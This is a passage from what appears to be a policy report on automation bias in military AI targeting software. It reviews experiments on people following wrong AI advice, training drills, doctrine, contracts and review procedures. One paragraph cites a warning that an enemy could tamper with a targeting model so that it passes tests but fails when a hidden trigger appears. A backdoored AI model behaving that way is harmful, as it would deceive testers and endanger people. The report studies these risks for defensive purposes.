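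People do not always learn which warnings deserve attention. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports an experiment in which students did a visual detection task with a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how informative the indicator was, but kept responding to useless warnings throughout the experiment. Useless warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display merged them with the information the students were judging. A prompt printed over a target image might therefore hold attention better than one in a side panel, but it would do more harm if it were wrong.

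An officer may also take a prompt to mean that the advice is probably wrong, and so under-trust a system whose displayed confidence is accurate. The prompt should therefore include the reason for the check, as in "90% likely to be right; check required because of nearby housing." Peters and Visser cite evidence that trust and distrust are related but separate, rather than opposite ends of one scale. If that holds for targeting software, an officer could learn to look for specific faults in a system without trusting it less overall.

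### Graded prompts

A system can prompt for partial checks as well as full ones. Alarm designers sometimes use several levels of alert, and the student-pilot experiment varied the number of levels. A targeting system could likewise show the operator a quick question when its estimate is somewhat uncertain and require a second source when the uncertainty is high.

Suppose a quick question lowers the payoff by 0.2, catches 10% of errors and leads users to reject 1% of correct advice. A thorough check lowers the payoff by 10, catches 80% of errors and leads users to reject 5% of correct advice. With *L* = 100 and *B* = 20, the best policy is to accept advice that is more than about 96% likely to be correct, ask the quick question between 85% and 96%, require the thorough check between 77% and 85%, and reject anything lower. Users would then see the thorough check only when it had a fair chance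 of finding an error, which should slow habituation.

### Time pressure and wrong advice

A prompt may also fail because the user has no time to think. In the Stanford Daily opinion piece *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) argues for friction in military AI, citing a Wharton School experiment. According to Gupta, a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would accept a wrong AI answer rather than reject it. The results in the original paper are more complicated.

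In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot. They had secretly set the chatbot to give right answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others. In the first of three experiments, people without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71% right when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed 80% of its wrong answers.

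The second experiment gave 228 of 485 participants a 30-second limit per puzzle. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the limit did not increase how often they followed wrong advice (72% with the limit, 75% without). People with the limit followed right advice less often (67% compared with 80%), but the difference between the limit's effects on following right and wrong advice was not statistically significant. Some people may have run out of time before entering the right answer.

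The tripled odds come from an analysis of all three experiments combined, which compared following a wrong answer with overriding it *and* getting the puzzle right. The estimated odds ratio was 3.19 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88), so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly tenfold. Under time pressure, correct overrides fell by about 12 percentage points to 6%, while failed overrides, in which people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one, rose by about 8 points to 14%. Time pressure thus reduced people's ability to find the right answer much more than their willingness to disagree.

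An officer who rejects a wrong strike recommendation has prevented that strike, even if they then misidentify the vehicle. In such cases, the experiment gives little evidence that a short deadline makes officers approve more wrong strikes. But if the officer must choose the correct target from several, rejecting the advice and then choosing another wrong target could be as bad as following it.

A pathology study provides weak evidence that time pressure increases reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the average weight that 28 participants gave to an AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they were short of time, a small but statistically significant difference.

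Shaw and Nave's third experiment is more encouraging. Participants who earned money for right answers and got feedback after each puzzle overrode 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%. Few interventions improve both rates. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of money from that of feedback, and officers in combat usually get little feedback. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) recommends interfaces that encourage users to pause and verify, which none of the three experiments tested.

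A prompt should also let the user answer "cannot tell". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong. People were more willing to suspend judgement when money was at stake, with or without advice. If an officer can only choose "confirm" or "reject", they cannot give the answer that would send the drone back for another look.

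### Can a force afford to slow down?

An enemy who doesn't use prompts could act first, which is a serious objection to them when the target can fire back or leave. The loss from delay can be estimated. If launchers stay in place for 30 minutes on average and leave at random times, about 6% will leave during a two-minute check. If a missed target counts as a loss of 20 units, the expected loss is 1.2 units per real launcher, close to the loss in the first case above. During a ten-minute check, 28% will leave, and the expected loss rises to nearly 6 units. The loss would be much higher if the launcher might fire at a city in the meantime.

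The burden on staff may be smaller than it sounds, because several officers can check different targets at once. If the reported 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran war had led to 1,000 five-minute checks, the checks would have taken 83 hours in total. Assuming a steady flow of targets, that is about one desk staffed around the clock. Half-hour checks would have needed five or six desks. An enemy could try to increase this burden by using ambiguous decoys to trigger prompts.

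Limiting prompts to cases with high potential losses and low confidence answers much of the objection, but a fixed quota is a poor way to limit them. In Fukuchi and Yamada's experiment, the participant who gave up on the software after three failures was using a system that could give cues on only 20% of the images and gave none on the first five. Fukuchi and Yamada conclude that a system in real use should weigh each cue's drawbacks against its benefits, as the threshold rule does.

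Low confidence is also an unreliable trigger when the input data are wrong. The school at Minab was listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and software using that entry might not have reported low confidence. A prompt based on potential loss could still have appeared, because a building in a town may hold many civilians if the records are wrong. The prompt would have helped only if the reviewer had the time and access to check a recent satellite image.

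## Can training correct what operators believe about a system?

A prompt to check a recommendation helps only if the person checking can recognise an error. Training might teach that, as well as correct users' beliefs about how often errors occur. But "AI training" can mean very different things:

- General AI education covers how machine-learning systems work and why people over-rely on them.
- System instruction covers the record of one product, such as a detector that is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 82% in dust.
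- Error practice has operators use the product while it makes mistakes, and tells them afterwards which outputs were wrong.

Instruction on a specific system can teach an officer how often it is right, which general education cannot do. In the Canadian work on a combat identification aid, telling participants the aid's true reliability led them to rely on it appropriately. But that aid gave one simple signal. A targeting recommendation can go wrong in many ways, and knowing how often recommendations are right does not teach an officer to recognize a wrong one.

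Practice with system errors should work best because it shows users the mistakes that a good system rarely makes, along with the right answers. Without those answers, users may not notice the errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out that people mostly consult language models about things they don't already know. This makes mistakes hard for them to spot.

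### Why a warning is not enough

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check each diagnosis against the system's readings before ordering a repair. In the first experiment, the researchers told 42 people that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid made a wrong one, and 43% of the participants using it followed the wrong diagnosis. Of 14 people working without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

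Eleven of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to detect the mistake. But people who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it did not.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the wrong diagnosis and asked participants what they had seen. Of the eleven people who had followed the aid, five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five could not report them correctly. A log showing that an officer opened the drone video is therefore weak evidence that the officer absorbed what was in it.

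### What seeing a failure changes

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey provided the first evidence that seeing an aid fail changes how people check it. They used a process-control simulation with 24 participants and exposed some of them to rare failures of the aid during training. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, although the exposure did not completely eliminate inadequate checking.

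The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested the same idea in a larger group, 88 engineering students. Half saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed the final, wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
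|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference is statistically significant, but it is based on 11 errors and comes almost entirely from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. These numbers are too small to determine whether the benefit lasted.

The habit of checking lasted for the whole session. In the longer sessions, people who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and the difference did not shrink significantly. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. This is close to what a commander would want, because people kept checking the aid but regained their trust in it, and it was right most of the time.

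People seem to learn only about the type of failure they have seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained one group with an aid that failed to report two of ten faults, and gave them feedback on whether they had noticed. A second group only heard that failures might occur. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the second group failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of the first group. But when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all participants accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. In the team's earlier work, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them watch the system more closely when no alarm had sounded.

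An exercise that plants only false targets would therefore probably not teach officers to look for a launcher that the software failed to flag. Bahner and colleagues had only about ten people in each group, so the percentages are rough. By the second missed fault, the untrained group did almost as well as the trained one (22% failed to notice it, against 18%), because they had learned much the same lesson from one real failure. The trained group had learned it in practice, before the test began. That matters in war because the first launcher the software misses may fire.

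A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Manzey's experiment two years later fits this conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, since two of the 44 people who had seen a failure still followed the wrong advice. Practice with an aid that never fails may also teach people that checking is a waste of time.

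All three experiments took place in a laboratory and lasted hours rather than months. No published trial appears to have tested error practice with soldiers using a targeting system. The Army's live-fire event with drones that performed at different levels might have provided related evidence, but the drones broke.

### What West Point teaches

According to Kahn and colleagues, every West Point cadet, including English majors, learns about military technology and develops skills in "human–machine teaming", which means working responsibly with AI and other computing tools. The academy's theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield". Cadets also go through basic training and take courses such as "Introduction to Warfighting".

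This is mostly general education. The paper describes no exercise in which a decision aid failed and cadets then learned which of its outputs were wrong.

Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as young members of the public, but the study cannot show that West Point's teaching was the reason. Cadets chose to apply and the academy selected them, so they probably differed from the public before their first class. For example, 59% of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public group.

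Timing is another difficulty, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft had not become easier and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. But they write that some of the cadets' greater AI background is "undoubtedly" due to the spread of AI tools after 2022.

The study had no group of cadets without the training, which would have helped with both problems. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove the training made the difference. The headline of Defense One's news report, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), makes a stronger claim, although the researchers did not train anybody. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now."

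West Point could run a better test cheaply. It could randomly choose half the sections of a required course to take an AI module before the aircraft task, and the other half would take it afterwards. Both groups would then be tested in the same year.

The cadets' advantage also did not extend to correct advice, which they rejected about as often as the public did. That measure probably counts some cases in which they already agreed with the algorithm, however. If the result is real, it suggests that teaching people to resist bad advice doesn't automatically teach them to use good advice. A course that consists of warnings could even make them worse at using good advice.

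### A sample exercise

An army could build these findings into a one-day exercise. Staff would collect recorded recommendations from the software version now in service, choosing cases where someone had confirmed the right answer. Each officer would then go through these steps:

1. The officer estimates how many of the next 50 recommendations in clear weather will be right, and how many of the next 50 in dust.
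2. The officer accepts or rejects those 100 recommendations without feedback. One is wrong in clear weather and nine in dust, which matches the software's record. Staff mix in scenes with no recommendation, ten of which contain a launcher.
3. The officer does a drill in which half the recommendations are wrong, and knows this in advance. The drill also includes launchers that the software missed. After each decision, the screen shows the right answer and the detail that gave it away. Staff sometimes freeze the screen and ask what the officer saw.
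4. Staff show the software's real hit rate in each condition beside the officer's estimate.
5. The officer repeats the first two steps with new cases.

The drill makes half of its recommendations wrong because, at the software's real error rate, an officer would have to see about 500 recommendations in clear weather to encounter ten errors. The higher rate could leave officers thinking the software is worse than it is, so staff should tell them the drill's error rate beforehand and show them the software's real record afterwards.

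Some officers, chosen at random, should get a lecture on the software's record instead of the drill. Without that comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether officers improved because of the drill or because they had already taken the test once.

The table shows how staff might score one imaginary officer.

| | Actual rate or total | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated hit rate, clear weather | 98% | 90% | 96% |
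| Estimated hit rate, dust | 82% | 90% | 80% |
| Correct recommendations followed | 90 | 88 | 85 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Unflagged launchers missed | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Before the drill, the officer correctly estimates the overall hit rate at 90%, but underestimates the rate in clear weather by 8 percentage points and overestimates the rate in dust by 8. After the drill, each estimate is within 2 points of the true rate.

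The table scores responses to correct and wrong recommendations separately, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends after three studies of civilian tasks. After the drill, the officer rejects three more correct recommendations and six more wrong ones. If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target, the loss on the 100 recommendations falls from 182 units to 65. The loss would be 90 units if the officer rejected everything, so the software does more good than harm for this officer only after the drill.

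The scores can also show why training failed. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes between feedback that leaves a person's stated belief unchanged, feedback that changes it too little, and feedback that changes the belief but not the behaviour. An officer whose estimate for dust stays at 90% has not absorbed the feedback. One whose estimate drops to 80% but who still follows nine wrong recommendations may instead need more time per target or a better way to find errors. The paper also suggests that people who are repeatedly asked for their beliefs may start to answer carelessly, which is a reason to ask only before and after training.

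These scores are too imprecise for grading individuals. An officer who rejects seven of ten wrong recommendations could plausibly have a long-run rejection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. Forty officers would supply 400 such decisions, enough for a useful unit average, though it would be less precise than an average of 400 independent decisions.

The exercise could also attach stakes to officers' decisions about when to rely on the software. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool make errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. They then said how much they would pay to have it attempt a task, knowing they would earn money if it succeeded. People who had seen more errors offered less. A military version might give each officer a few extra drone flights to check the software's recommendations and record which ones they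 checked. Officers who had learned where the software fails would use most of their flights on targets in dust.

### Forgetting, software updates and lost skills

It is unclear how often an army would need to repeat the exercise. The longer sessions in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues lasted two hours, and trust had largely recovered by the end. An officer who reviews 20 recommendations a day could regain as much trust by evening. An army could find out how long the benefits last by retesting different groups after one, three and six months.

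Operators also need retraining after software updates, because an update can make an accurate belief wrong. Suppose an update raises the detector's hit rate in dust from 82% to 95%. The officer in the table, who expects 80%, now under-trusts it by 15 percentage points and may look for faults that engineers have fixed. An update that corrects biased confidence scores would cause similar trouble for officers who had learned to adjust for the bias, as people did in the experiment by Li and Steyvers.

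Repeating the whole exercise after every update would take a lot of time. A quicker approach is to run the new version on the old test cases, tell units which hit rates have changed, and repeat the drill only for new kinds of error. Staff would need to keep adding recent cases, because the old ones might not reveal a weakness that the update introduced.

Officers may also lose the skill they need to check a recommendation. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's staff school, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that repeatedly deferring to AI can erode commanders' judgement even when the AI makes their decisions more accurate. They draw on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it, and they want training with AI to teach officers not to over-rely on it. They also think people who routinely ignore useful tools may lack prudence,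 so they don't recommend avoiding the software. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't measure any loss of skill.

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants worked with an aid for two hours and then went back to working without it. Those whose aid had carried out repairs as well as diagnosing faults had become slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range, while those who had kept making the repairs themselves had improved. No group became significantly worse at diagnosing faults, perhaps because participants had kept checking the aid's diagnoses. The researchers warn that such a short experiment may understate what happens over months or years.

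The same experiment suggests how losing practice could make people check less thoroughly. For the most complex faults, checking a diagnosis required operating the system by hand as well as reading its gauges. People whose aid handled the repairs tended to read the gauges but skip the manual steps, which were the kind of work they no longer did.

An image analyst who approves the software's labels all day may stop practising how to tell a launcher from a grain truck. Staff should therefore run part of each exercise with the software switched off and compare the unaided scores from one exercise to the next.

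## What can doctrine, procurement and command practice change?

Even a well-trained officer has to use the software the service bought, at the pace the commander sets and with the evidence the rules require. The people who write the rules, sign the contracts and run headquarters can therefore change both what officers believe about an algorithm and what they can do once those beliefs are accurate.

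### What the current rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every strike.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, object that the directive leaves out software like Maven. The directive covers functions inside a weapon that find or rank targets for the operator, but its safeguards do not apply to a separate product that analyses intelligence and recommends targets, because that product is not a weapon. They think policymakers have neglected such products because a person still makes the final decision, which overlooks how much the software shapes that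 decision.

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify a target, even when decision-support software suggested it, but it doesn't specify how to test a model or what confidence figure to show.

| Rule | Status | Covers software like Maven? | Requirement that bears on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Binding Pentagon policy | Apparently not | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
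| Political Declaration, 2023 | Voluntary | Yes | Train users to understand a system's limits |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Political commitment | Yes | Test systems within defined uses |
| UK directive JSP 936, 2024 | Binding Ministry of Defence policy | Yes | Name senior officers responsible for AI |
| UN experts' draft, July 2026 | Basis for further talks | No | Make weapons predictable, traceable and explainable |

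The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A state could meet this with an hour-long lecture, but that would probably be much less effective than having people practice with a system that fails.

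NATO's principles call for "explicit, well-defined use cases" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Defining the use case matters because a hit rate means little without a stated task and conditions. The British directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, applies to AI across the Ministry of Defence and assigns its oversight to Responsible AI Senior Officers.

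The UN talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. A system that leaves the decision to an officer falls outside them, but their draft text would still be a useful model. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft called for human judgement and control, and for testing in realistic and variable conditions. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, also called on states to ensure that operators and commanders understand what a weapon can and cannot do. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates in September to keep the provisions on bias, traceability and explainability.

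The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. In November, a review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

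### Faster adoption at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims for an "AI-first" force and treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. In June, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

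The Pentagon retains its older commitments to responsible AI but has few people to enforce them. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects about six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps staff apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

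Ten projects out of more than 300 cannot show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, unless someone monitors a system in use, no one can tell its users when its hit rate has changed.

Congress may impose firmer duties through draft rules that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June as part of its annual defence bill. The rules would require systems to give controllers adequate monitoring data and to record the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). They would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work in realistic settings against adaptive enemies, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

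The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it might apply to decision-support software, depending on the final definitions. Even "autonomous weapons", the established term, has no agreed definition, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

These rules were not yet law in early December. The House had passed its own bill, but the full Senate had not voted on the committee's version, and staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). On 3 December the Pentagon published plans for a new autonomous warfare command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that support for it in the bill was in doubt. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The idea behind the rules would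 probably survive, because much of the Senate text comes from a bill by Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the committee in the new Congress.

### State performance limits for each condition

An aircraft's manual lists the strongest crosswind the aircraft can land in. Doctrine could require a similar statement for every targeting algorithm, such as "98% of recommendations right in clear weather, 82% in dust, untested in snow". The statement should also give the share of test objects that were hostile, because more of the same detector's alerts will be wrong where hostile objects are rare.

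Such a statement corrects users' beliefs and lets a commander set a rule for each condition. Suppose again that a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target, and that half of 100 recommendations come in clear weather and half in dust. The commander could let officers approve recommendations in clear weather but require a second source in dust. If the second source exposes eight of the nine errors in dust and leads officers to reject four of the 41 correct recommendations, the total loss is 44 units, not counting the delay. The loss would be 90 units if officers rejected everything and 200 if they accepted everything.

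The figures cover only what the testers tried. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and fails when a particular trigger appears. An officer should read the statement as a record of past tests and treat the model's performance in untested conditions as unknown, even if its reported confidence is high.

### Mark what AI wrote

If a label had shown that the false report about a Chinese ship came from AI, its readers would have known to ask how the analyst had checked the claim.

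MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September. It treats AI-generated code as unverified input, holds developers accountable for it and requires them to record which models and versions they used. The instruction does not cover intelligence reports, but an equivalent could require each AI-generated claim in those reports to carry the model's name, the sources it used and the name of anyone who had checked it. This information would stay attached when someone copied the claim into another report.

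The mark would also help readers avoid counting one source twice. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50% chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts, and a report of weapons parts is four times as likely if the ship is carrying them than if it isn't. One report should raise the officer's estimate to 80%, and a second, independent report should raise it to 94%. If both reports repeat the same chatbot answer, the estimate should stay at 80%, but the officer would need a record of origin to know that they share a source.

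A label on AI-generated text shows where a claim came from but does not show how likely the claim is to be true. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from software, so readers might reject a sound report because of its label. If nearly every report contained some AI-generated text, readers would also learn almost nothing from a label on the whole report. It would be more useful to mark individual claims and show who checked each one.

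### Verify independently and log the results

Doctrine could require the person verifying a target to check evidence that the recommendation did not use. For a building in a town, this could be a satellite image taken within the past month. A rule that "a human must verify the target" leaves the choice of evidence open. At Minab, checking the school against the target database would have wrongly confirmed it as a target.

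Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting. That would be excessive for a system with many reliable outputs, since repeated checks cause delay and can become routine. Reviewers would use their time better under a stricter rule for strikes that would do great harm if the data were wrong and a lighter rule for other strikes.

The benefit lasts only if units learn from their checks. A log can record that an officer overrode 12 of 100 recommendations, but not whether those overrides were right. A unit should investigate a random sample of recommendations, including rejected ones, and tell users how often the software and its reviewers were right in each condition. A sample of 100 cases from 2,000 would estimate a 90% hit rate to within about six percentage points, if investigators could establish the truth in each case.

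Such a log would give officers some of the feedback they usually lack in war, but they may leave out embarrassing cases if commanders use the log to punish them. American civil aviation reduces this problem with a confidential reporting system that gives pilots limited protection from penalties. An army could do something similar for honest mistakes and near misses while still prosecuting crimes.

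### Give someone the job, and write it into the contract

Someone has to keep these records up to date. A responsible-AI officer could withdraw an old performance statement after a software update, commission new tests and tell commanders when the scores are too high. The officer would need access to operational data and the authority to restrict a system's use, because without them the job would be mostly paperwork.

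The officer also depends on what the supplier has agreed to provide. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose standards that would make suppliers show that their systems are reliable and that the military can monitor them. They also suggest requiring human-readable records of a model's reasoning. Since explanations do not always help users spot errors, a contract should require evidence that reviewers catch more errors with the record than without it.

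Procurement officials can write requirements about model behaviour into contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes recent guidance that requires language models to put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. The guidance implements a presidential order against "woke AI", but a clause on uncertainty could also be useful in targeting. Contractors get 15 business days to respond to a notice about a bad output, which is too slow for targeting. A targeting contract would need a way to warn users immediately.

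A contract can also specify which checks the software does and which it leaves to users. Some users reportedly believed that Maven flagged stale intelligence. The clause "this version does not check the age of its sources", repeated on the screen, would have been an easy way to correct that belief.

### Does accountability make people check?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that uses AI to generate or recommend targets. Whether this reduces automation bias depends on what the person has to answer for, according to experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues.

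In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, published in 2000, students did a simplified flying task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. They could detect both kinds of error from their instruments. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as responding quickly, did not have the same effect.

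A commander who praises officers for targets processed per hour holds them accountable for speed. Adding their names to the approval record may do little if their next promotion depends on the hourly count.

In an earlier experiment with airline pilots, however, telling pilots that they were accountable did not significantly reduce their errors. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. With only 25 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

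Accountability for accuracy should also cover both accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. If investigators question officers only after wrong strikes, an officer can avoid blame by rejecting every recommendation. If commanders also reviewed a random sample of approvals and rejections, officers would have a reason to use good advice too.

### Does a second person help?

Requiring two people to approve a strike can reduce the harm from wrong recommendations. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of right ones. If two reviewers work independently and either can stop a strike, they will catch 84% of the wrong recommendations and reject about 10% of the right ones. If a missed target counts as one unit of loss and a wrong strike as 20, adding the second reviewer cuts the expected loss from about 85 units to 41 for 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong.

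In an experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not announced (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong instructions (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced only errors of commission. In a later study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, crews again did no better than individuals, and neither training nor an on-screen prompt to verify the automation had a detectable effect. The result for the prompt should concern armies, because the participants were professionals doing something close to their own job.

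People may check less carefully when they expect a colleague to do it. If each reviewer in the example relaxes and catches only 40% of errors, the pair catches 64%, which is hardly better than one careful reviewer. Two reviewers who look at the same screen and discuss it also tend to make the same mistakes.

The experiments tested crews who worked together, so another arrangement might still work better. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) recommends separating the person who finds a target from the person who authorises the strike. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, says American practice already largely does this. But the second check adds little if the second person receives only the first one's conclusion. The second person should see different evidence and record a judgement before learning what the first one decided.

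### Patriot and Aegis as a comparison of services

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 CSET report by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, argues that organisations can lead people to rely on similar machines in different ways. One of its cases compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, both of which can defend against aircraft and missiles with a great deal of automation. According to the report, the Army encouraged crews to trust the automated system, whereas the Navy kept people in control and used automation to carry out their intentions.

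The training that Patriot crews received before the 2003 shootdowns fits this account. The case also shows why telling individual operators to be more sceptical may be futile. A new soldier learns from drills, manuals and senior colleagues what the unit considers a normal response, and may have less than a minute to depart from it.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of doctrine, though. Patriot crews prepared for ballistic missiles that would leave little time to react, while an Aegis ship had a captain and a larger team aboard. The two systems also had different software and operated around different numbers of friendly aircraft. The Navy's approach also hasn't prevented terrible mistakes. USS Vincennes was an Aegis ship, and so was USS Gettysburg, which mistakenly shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024.

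CSET's case is good evidence that two services can develop different habits around automation, but weak evidence that the Navy's habits are safer. A service could test which habits are safer by training half its crews with automatic engagement as the default and half with manual approval, then giving both groups the same simulated attacks and friendly aircraft.

### Options that never reach the commander

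The discussion so far assumes that the user can see the recommendation that needs questioning. In Talbert's "triage trap", however, the software discards a possibility before the commander knows it exists. A commander shown a single highlighted building cannot compare it with one the software ranked too low to display.

Suppose the software examines 1,000 sites and shows 20, of which 18 are valid targets. A commander who believes 90% of the displayed sites are valid has calibrated trust in those recommendations. The commander could still be badly wrong about the 980 sites the software left out, and no confidence score, explanation or checklist attached to the 20 would reveal that.

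Talbert describes a training exercise in which he played for the enemy side. An AI system monitoring hotel cameras failed to track a man who left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. It moved that camera's feed down the list, below more confident matches elsewhere. An analyst found the man by rewinding the footage after another sensor suggested that he had left. A single anecdote can't show how often this happens, but an enemy who learns what the software ranks highly can try to exploit it.

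A commander who assumes that the software's list contains everything important is making an error of omission, which is a form of automation bias. Talbert says this is not automation bias, because the commander is not giving a visible option too much weight, but that only rules out errors of commission. An accurate statement of how many real targets the software misses would help counter the error, although it would not show which ones they are.

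Human staffs also filter options, and a commander could not read 1,000 entries. Talbert accepts the need for speed in missile defence, but for slower decisions he wants doctrine to state when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations or its own uncertainty. If the proposed target is a single building, the software might have to show the building's second most likely use and the option of not striking.

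Staff could also inspect a random sample of what the software discarded. If 20 of 1,000 discarded sites mattered, a sample of 50 would have about a 35% chance of containing none of them. Occasional spot checks could miss the problem, so staff would need to pool results over many days. They could also give the software cases with known answers, as in a training exercise, and see which ones it discards.

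Talbert's other proposals concern the final decision. He would hide the software's confidence until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. The analyst would already have seen the recommendation, though, and hiding that too would make the judgement more independent. He would also have the decision-maker give a one-sentence reason for each strike, though he admits this may become a ritual. His simplest suggestion is to make questioning a target as easy as approving it. If approval takes one click and a challenge takes five, the design favours approval before anyone has looked at the evidence.

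### Can a last-minute override fix a bad system?

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that overriding individual recommendations in combat is the least reliable way to correct a faulty algorithm. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so the soldiers look for other clues, such as where a van is going and when. Santoro says that if those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers could in principle build them into a model. If they are not, it is unclear why a tired soldier with seconds to decide should do better than the model.

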